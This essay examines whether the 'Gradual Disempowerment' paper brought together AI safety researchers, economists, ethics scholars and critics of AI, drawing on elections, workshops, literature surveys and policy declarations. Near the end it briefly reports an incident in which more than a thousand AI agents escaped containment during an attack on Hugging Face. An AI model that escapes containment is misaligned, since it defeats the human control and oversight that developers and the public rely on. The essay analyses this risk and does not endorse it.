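Most opponents of data centres complained about local effects. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land and noise. Slade and colleagues cite a Gallup poll in which 72% of respondents named the environment or their quality of life. In Texas, the newly elected agriculture commissioner told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere worried about their water (*AI data centres took a beating in the midterm elections*, 2026). Texan candidates also attacked a tax exemption that may cost the state $3.3 billion (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

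Some of this opposition also predates public interest in AI. Black environmental organisers had fought over utility bills and pollution for years, as Mahoney (2026) wrote in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

Polls disagree about how much the issue mattered. A Republican pollster found that AI drove only 1% of votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in an exit poll, a majority of voters called data centres a top issue (Reason, 2026, *It was a data center election after all*). The results differ most likely because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter can consider data centres very important and still choose a candidate because of prices or the president.

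Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said in a Newsweek webinar that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control", and weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. This is close to describing gradual disempowerment, but it is one adviser's impression, and none of the reported measures restricted replacing people with AI.

If a company paid for its own power and water and built its data center in an empty desert, ranchers would have their water back and most of the complaints would disappear. But an insurer in Ohio could still replace its claims clerks with AI, because the AI can run on chips anywhere.

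Data centres are also unusually easy to oppose, because they occupy a particular site, make noise and need a council's approval. An employer's decision to stop hiring graduates creates no site or noise for people to object to, and no public body has to vote on it.

Voters who block data centres could protect workers without intending to. The price of compute puts a ceiling on wages for work that AI can do, and a shortage of data centres would raise that ceiling by making compute more expensive. Forty towns are far too few to raise it if developers can build in the next county. A national moratorium might raise it, but only while companies could not rent enough compute abroad.

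### What would restore human influence

The 2023 strike by the Writers Guild of America, which Jedlička mentions, came closer to the problem because the writers were defending their place in the work itself. Film and television writers stopped work for almost five months, and the studios agreed not to count AI-generated text as a writer's work or force writers to use AI. The writers won because the studios still needed them, and the writers have to negotiate again whenever the contract expires.

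The measures people have tried or proposed differ greatly in how much they would do about replacement:

| Measure | Likely effect on the replacement of people |
|---|---|
| A town bans data centres | Almost none, because the company builds elsewhere |
| A state ends its tax subsidies | Small, through slightly more expensive compute |
| A country pauses construction | A delay, if companies can't use compute abroad |
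| A union limits the use of AI in its contract | Direct, while employers still need its members |
| A law requires officials who can refuse an order | Direct, while the government obeys the law |

Voters in one Wisconsin community did address who decides, by giving themselves the right to approve or reject any development costing more than $450 million. A ban settles only one question, but voters can use this right again on projects that nobody has thought of yet. Harwood's voters rejected a weaker version of the measure.

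Over several decades, labour movements in many countries won shorter hours and the right to bargain, but they did so while employers still needed workers, as with the ten-hour day in Britain's mills. To restore human influence, a movement would have to win similar rights over decisions inside companies and governments, such as whether a tax office may dismiss the officials who could run it without AI. It would also need to find allies abroad and act while strikes and votes still worked.

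Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. He says that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power for decades, and that events could follow Kulveit and colleagues' scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also warns against assuming that societies will correct themselves just because they usually have.

Jedlička concludes that the gradual scenarios are unlikely to unfold as described, which is easy to accept because almost any detailed scenario is unlikely. But Kulveit and colleagues' main claim is about where the process ends, and people could lose their influence after riots, partial bans and different policies in Europe and China as well as through a smooth decline. For example, ten mutually exclusive routes to disempowerment, each with a 4% chance, would together give it a 40% chance. Jedlička shows that there are more routes than Kulveit and colleagues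 considered, including some on which people keep control. That makes disempowerment less certain, but he doesn't estimate how many of the routes lead to it, so he doesn't show that it is unlikely.

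## Whether the framing brought the groups together

Jedlička disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about how people would react, but he welcomes their interest in society. Economists and ethics scholars also had reason to welcome it, since they already study wages, taxes and public officials. If the framing brought the groups together, their members should by now share some vocabulary, meet and write together, make the same demands of governments, and treat one another with less suspicion.

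AI also improved a great deal between January 2025 and December 2026, and people who disagree about much else may have started talking to each other because the subject had become urgent. So the best evidence of the paper's own influence is an event its authors organised or a writer who credits them.

### Who spoke at the workshops

Four of the six authors organised a workshop on society after AGI alongside the ICML conference in July 2025. Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, names them as Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Kulveit. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* lists thirteen speakers. One came from a political science department and one from a law faculty, but none from an economics department.

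The most useful exchange began with the political scientist Morgan MacInnes. Drawing on historical cases and work with Allan Dafoe, he argued that technological competition has sometimes pushed states into treating their own citizens worse. In the next talk, Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, replied with a game-theory model in which citizens keep their welfare if only two states compete. This was a real dispute about the second premise, though Patell's assumption of two competitors is restrictive.

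Duvenaud writes in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* that nobody had proposed a plausible future in which human interests survive, and that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He also worried that the event would make it look as if experts had the problem under control.

The organisers found a broader group for their second workshop, in San Diego that December. The draft programme in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* included Anton Korinek on the economics of transformative AI and two ethics scholars, Iason Gabriel on "Resisting Disempowerment" and Atoosa Kasirzadeh on "Taking post-AGI human power seriously". Gabriel's title is one of the clearest cases of an ethics scholar using the paper's vocabulary. But Kulveit and colleagues had already cited Korinek and Kasirzadeh as forerunners, so the organisers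 seem to have gathered likely allies rather than won over opponents.

*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* listed the economist Samuel Hammond and Michael Muthukrishna, who studies cultural evolution, as speakers for the third workshop, in Berkeley in May 2026. Several other speakers were well known in AI safety, including Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, whose earlier scenarios Kulveit and colleagues had built on. The list did not include Gabriel or Kasirzadeh.

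Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani do not appear on any of the three lists. One reason may be the premise of the invitation to San Diego, in which the organisers assumed that AI would eventually be transformative and that people would be able to control it, and asked what should happen next. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a world too distant to plan for, and many ethics scholars doubt that it is coming. The format suited economists best because they are used to accepting assumptions for the sake of a model.

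Proponents of AI as normal technology were meeting AI safety researchers elsewhere. Their joint essay with the *AI 2027* team grew out of a workshop that CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, hosted in the same month as Duvenaud's first workshop. Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* with sixteen other people, including three researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield. People from several of the groups wrote this paper together, but it is about how to test what AI can do. Nobody from the *AI 2027* team took part, nor did any of the six people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

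### How often the two research fields engage with each other

Until mid-2025, AI safety and AI ethics papers very rarely discussed each other's positions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from the two fields. They had a language model score nearly all of them on how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They themselves checked 272 of the scores. About 95% of the papers did little of either.

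Only 59 papers did both, while another 32 engaged with the other field mainly to reject its view of the problem. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's view in this way (1.48% against 0.34%). But most papers never mentioned the other field (75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers).

Of the few papers that bridged the divide, only six dealt with the theme that making each AI system safe does not make many systems safe together. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar claim about society as a whole, so their paper could have helped fill this gap. The study cannot show whether it did, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped collecting papers in July 2025, when *Gradual Disempowerment* was less than six months old. A repeat of the study that included later papers would be more informative.

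In *Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), published in November, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro are still deeply suspicious of AI safety. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the language of safety.

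This result is partly due to how Silva and Oduro classified papers. They assigned each paper to one field and defined research on discrimination as ethics, so a paper mainly about racism could hardly count as safety. The rise in safety papers doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show that safety research grew at the expense of ethics.

They conclude that the prevailing idea of safety determines whose suffering is treated as a catastrophe and whose is treated as mere bias. The same criticism applies to Kulveit and colleagues, who say little about whom institutions serve now.

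### Policies the groups agree on

In their joint essay, the *AI 2027* team and the proponents of AI as normal technology agree on six points of policy. They want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that governments should watch for companies whose AI is rapidly improving in secret.

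The other two agreements bear directly on gradual disempowerment. Both sides say that AI must not make important decisions or control critical systems, and their examples include government decision-making. They also say it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, because people will benefit from it and learn more about its risks. (They add that they don't want to force AI into everything as fast as possible.)

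Suppose a tax office has AI draft every decision and an official sign each one. The office complies with the ban because the AI formally decides nothing, and it is spreading AI in the way both sides welcome. But after ten years, the officials may no longer know how to reach a decision without an AI draft. Kulveit and colleagues fear this kind of change, and nothing proposed in Asterisk's essay would prevent it.

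The ban may also be temporary. *AI 2027* says in a footnote that it could make sense to hand important decisions to AI once developers have rigorously shown that it is aligned or under control. Meeting that condition would not solve the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe, which does not depend on misaligned AI.

A much broader coalition came closer to their view. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, held a meeting in New Orleans to agree on principles. The preamble to its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) warns of a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decision-making roles. This warning is very similar to gradual disempowerment, though it uses different terms.

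Dawn reported that the coalition behind the prohuman AI declaration included the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, progressives, trade unions and faith groups. Daron Acemoglu and Yoshua Bengio also signed the declaration, according to Particle News' *Broad coalition unveils prohuman AI declaration calling for human control*. Catherine Bracy of TechEquity, which leads an alliance of more than 40 left-leaning groups in California, attended the meeting. In *The Critics are Right*, she recalls that she had never met 97% of the people in the room but agreed with them to a remarkable extent.

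The declaration is the best example of a joint demand that resembles the paper's argument. Turning it into law would be harder, because Bannon and a teachers' union can agree that humans should be in charge of AI but disagree about who those humans should be.

### Whether existential warnings distract the public

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

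Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, others read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated AI's capacity to cause harm, how likely that harm was and how much it would matter.

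The table shows how the existential headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group:

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
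| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only one figure in the last three rows is negative, though all of them should be if existential warnings distracted people. That drop of 0.42 was on the edge of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Most of the small increases in concern about immediate harm were not significant after correction. The safest conclusion is that the headlines made people worry somewhat more about extinction and had no consistent effect on their other worries. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, whichever headlines they read.

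The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry. They are not evidence about funding or scholars' attention. Participants can rate two harms as very serious, but money, front-page space and research time given to one harm can't also be given to the other. The experiments also measured opinions right after participants read a few headlines, so they can't show what years of such coverage would do.

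The dispute over the tone of these warnings also continued. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the result but objected that Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing it.

Hoes and Gilardi finished their experiments before *Gradual Disempowerment* came out, and its argument might affect readers differently from headlines about extinction. In tests of campaign messages, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found more support for messages about near harms, such as lost jobs, than for messages about extinction. Some of the team work for organisations that campaign on AI, so an independent test would be more convincing. An argument that starts with jobs and ends with humanity's future could appeal to people worried about either.

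### People who crossed the line

Jess Whittlestone, a British AI policy researcher, is one writer who explicitly credits the paper. In a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's warning about the end of humanity and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. People on Twitter mocked the senator. About two years later, Whittlestone argued in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk* that the two threats might not be so different, because if AI did almost all work, people could become too powerless to control the resources they need to survive.

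She thinks people worried about extreme risks have neglected job losses because they see them as somebody else's subject. Treating job losses as a question of power would also change the remedies. A universal basic income gives people money, but she wants to know how people without jobs could have power. She suggests a society might forbid the automation of certain jobs in politics, the economy and infrastructure so that humanity keeps control of them.

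Whittlestone also proposes a coalition with groups that worry about people losing their place in society, such as disabled people or those who struggle with technology. She argues that both sides want to know what kind of power people need for a good life and how to separate it from work. These questions could connect the two research traditions, since Roytburg and Miller say safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control and ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice.

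But the coalition might disagree about which jobs to protect. A list designed to keep humanity in control would include judges and the engineers who run power grids, but probably not call-centre workers. Whittlestone recognises that such a list makes less sense to someone who is mainly concerned about the people losing their jobs.

David Krueger, another of the paper's six authors, reached beyond his own group through politics. In March 2026 he helped organise a protest of about 200 people in San Francisco. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* calls it the largest AI safety protest in American history. In April he joined Max Tegmark on a panel that Senator Sanders convened about AI's threat to humanity (Broadband Breakfast, *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists*, 2026).

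In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, Sanders, who had long campaigned on inequality and workers' rights, listed jobs, equality, democracy and "maybe the human race" among the things AI could destroy. The list combines the concerns of economists, ethics scholars and AI safety researchers, but Sanders lists them separately, whereas Kulveit and colleagues argue that one leads to another.

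### New disagreements on the left

Sanders's change of emphasis also divided his own side. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna devoted an episode of their podcast to his panel. In the description of *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), they call the panel the latest stop on his "descent into doomerism". Brian Merchant, who writes about labour and technology, told Understanding AI that Sanders's talk of existential risk was "alienating" to some people on the labour left.

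Activists have had similar trouble working together. In February 2026 the safety group Pause AI and the left-leaning group Pull the Plug held a joint protest in Britain. One participant who feared extinction complained afterwards that most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and generically hostile to big technology companies. Bracy, in turn, complains that AI safety groups seem to save their harshest criticism for progressives.

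The groups disagree most over whether AI is capable at all. In *The left is missing out on AI*, published by the newsletter Transformer in February, Kagan-Kans (2026) accused the left of refusing to take the technology seriously. He quoted four left-leaning magazines that described language models as little more than machines for predicting or rearranging words. Cory Doctorow had called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine" two months earlier. Kagan-Kans traced this view mainly to Bender and the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, which has around 8,000 citations.

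The quotations show that some influential writers considered the question of AI's abilities settled, a position that this year's mathematical results have made much harder to defend. A few quotations cannot establish what a political movement thinks, though, and Kagan-Kans acknowledged Sanders as an exception.

The replies were hostile. Aftermath told its readers not to bother with the article. Merchant, in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, described Transformer as a newsletter of effective altruism, a movement whose members have done much to fund and staff AI safety. Bracy, however, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans. She thinks it hardly matters politically whether AGI is near, because AI is already changing society and the left needs a convincing story about what it wants instead.

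Someone who thinks AI is autocomplete rejects the first premise, that AI becomes cheaper than people in nearly all roles. They could still accept part of the argument, because employers and governments sometimes replace people with machines that do the job badly, as Australia did with Robodebt. Merchant says many people in the labour movement see AI as the latest technology for automating jobs and watching workers. But if AI does those jobs badly, institutions would still need people to repair the damage, which would limit how much influence people lose.

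Other critics object to both sides of the debate between AI safety and normal technology. Audrey Watters, who writes about technology in education, did so in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk at California State University on 23 November 2026. Watters (2026) argues that people who predict extinction exaggerate what AI can do and ignore society's ability to respond. But she thinks the word "normal" makes AI sound inevitable, like the next step in a story of progress that nobody chose.

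Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who studied industrial automation in post-war America. Noble argued that engineers depend on companies and governments for their work, so they tend to build what those in power want rather than simply following the science. Watters wants people to ask whom a technology serves and to remember that they can refuse it.

She admits that her reading of Narayanan and Kapoor may be ungenerous, and in one respect it is. They don't ask people to accept whatever AI companies build, and their proposals for resilience are meant to give society more choice. She also contrasts their essay with their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, although the book attacked only the kinds of AI that don't work as advertised. Her criticism of the label is stronger, because calling a technology normal may discourage people from asking whether a school or a welfare office should use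 it at all.

Watters's question about power is close to Kulveit and colleagues' subject. But like Jedlička, she objects to any account in which technology has all the agency, and she would probably include theirs.

### Which groups moved, and why

The verdict differs for each pair of groups:

| Groups | Are they closer? | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers and economists | Yes, especially on large-scale job losses | Better AI, with some help from the framing |
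| AI safety researchers and ethics scholars | A few individuals are, but most are not | The framing, together with earlier work by Kasirzadeh |
| AI safety researchers and normal-technology proponents | Yes on near-term policy, but not on disempowerment | Direct talks about the pace of AI progress |
| Economists and ethics scholars | Barely, apart from a shared workshop programme | The framing |
| Economists and normal-technology proponents | They were already close, because both emphasise slow adoption | Neither the framing nor better AI |
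| Ethics scholars and normal-technology proponents | No, and some critics now reject the word "normal" | The label that Narayanan and Kapoor chose |

"Gradual Disempowerment" led to the workshops and Whittlestone's essay. The case that it led to the rest is much weaker. Korinek and Kasirzadeh were already working on related problems. The American actors' union endorsed a Californian AI safety bill in 2024, so labour and AI safety had also found common ground before the paper appeared.

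Alex Imas and Molly Kinder attributed their change of mind to better AI, not to the paper. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab would probably have published the economists' statement in July even without the paper.

Events also affected politicians more visibly than the framing did. When Sanders floated a ban on superintelligent AI in September, he referred to the attack on Hugging Face, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That attack fits the older fear that AI systems will act against people's wishes far better than the fear that people will slowly lose influence.

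Better AI could even have pushed some groups apart, since it gave AI safety researchers more reason for alarm while some critics on the left continued to deny that the technology was capable. An experiment could separate the effect of the framing from that of better AI. Researchers could give economists and ethics scholars the same description of what AI can do, then give half of them an argument about a sudden takeover and the other half an argument about gradual disempowerment. They could then ask which policies each person would support and whether they would work with AI safety researchers on them. If both halves gave similar answers, the framing would have added little to the effect of better AI.
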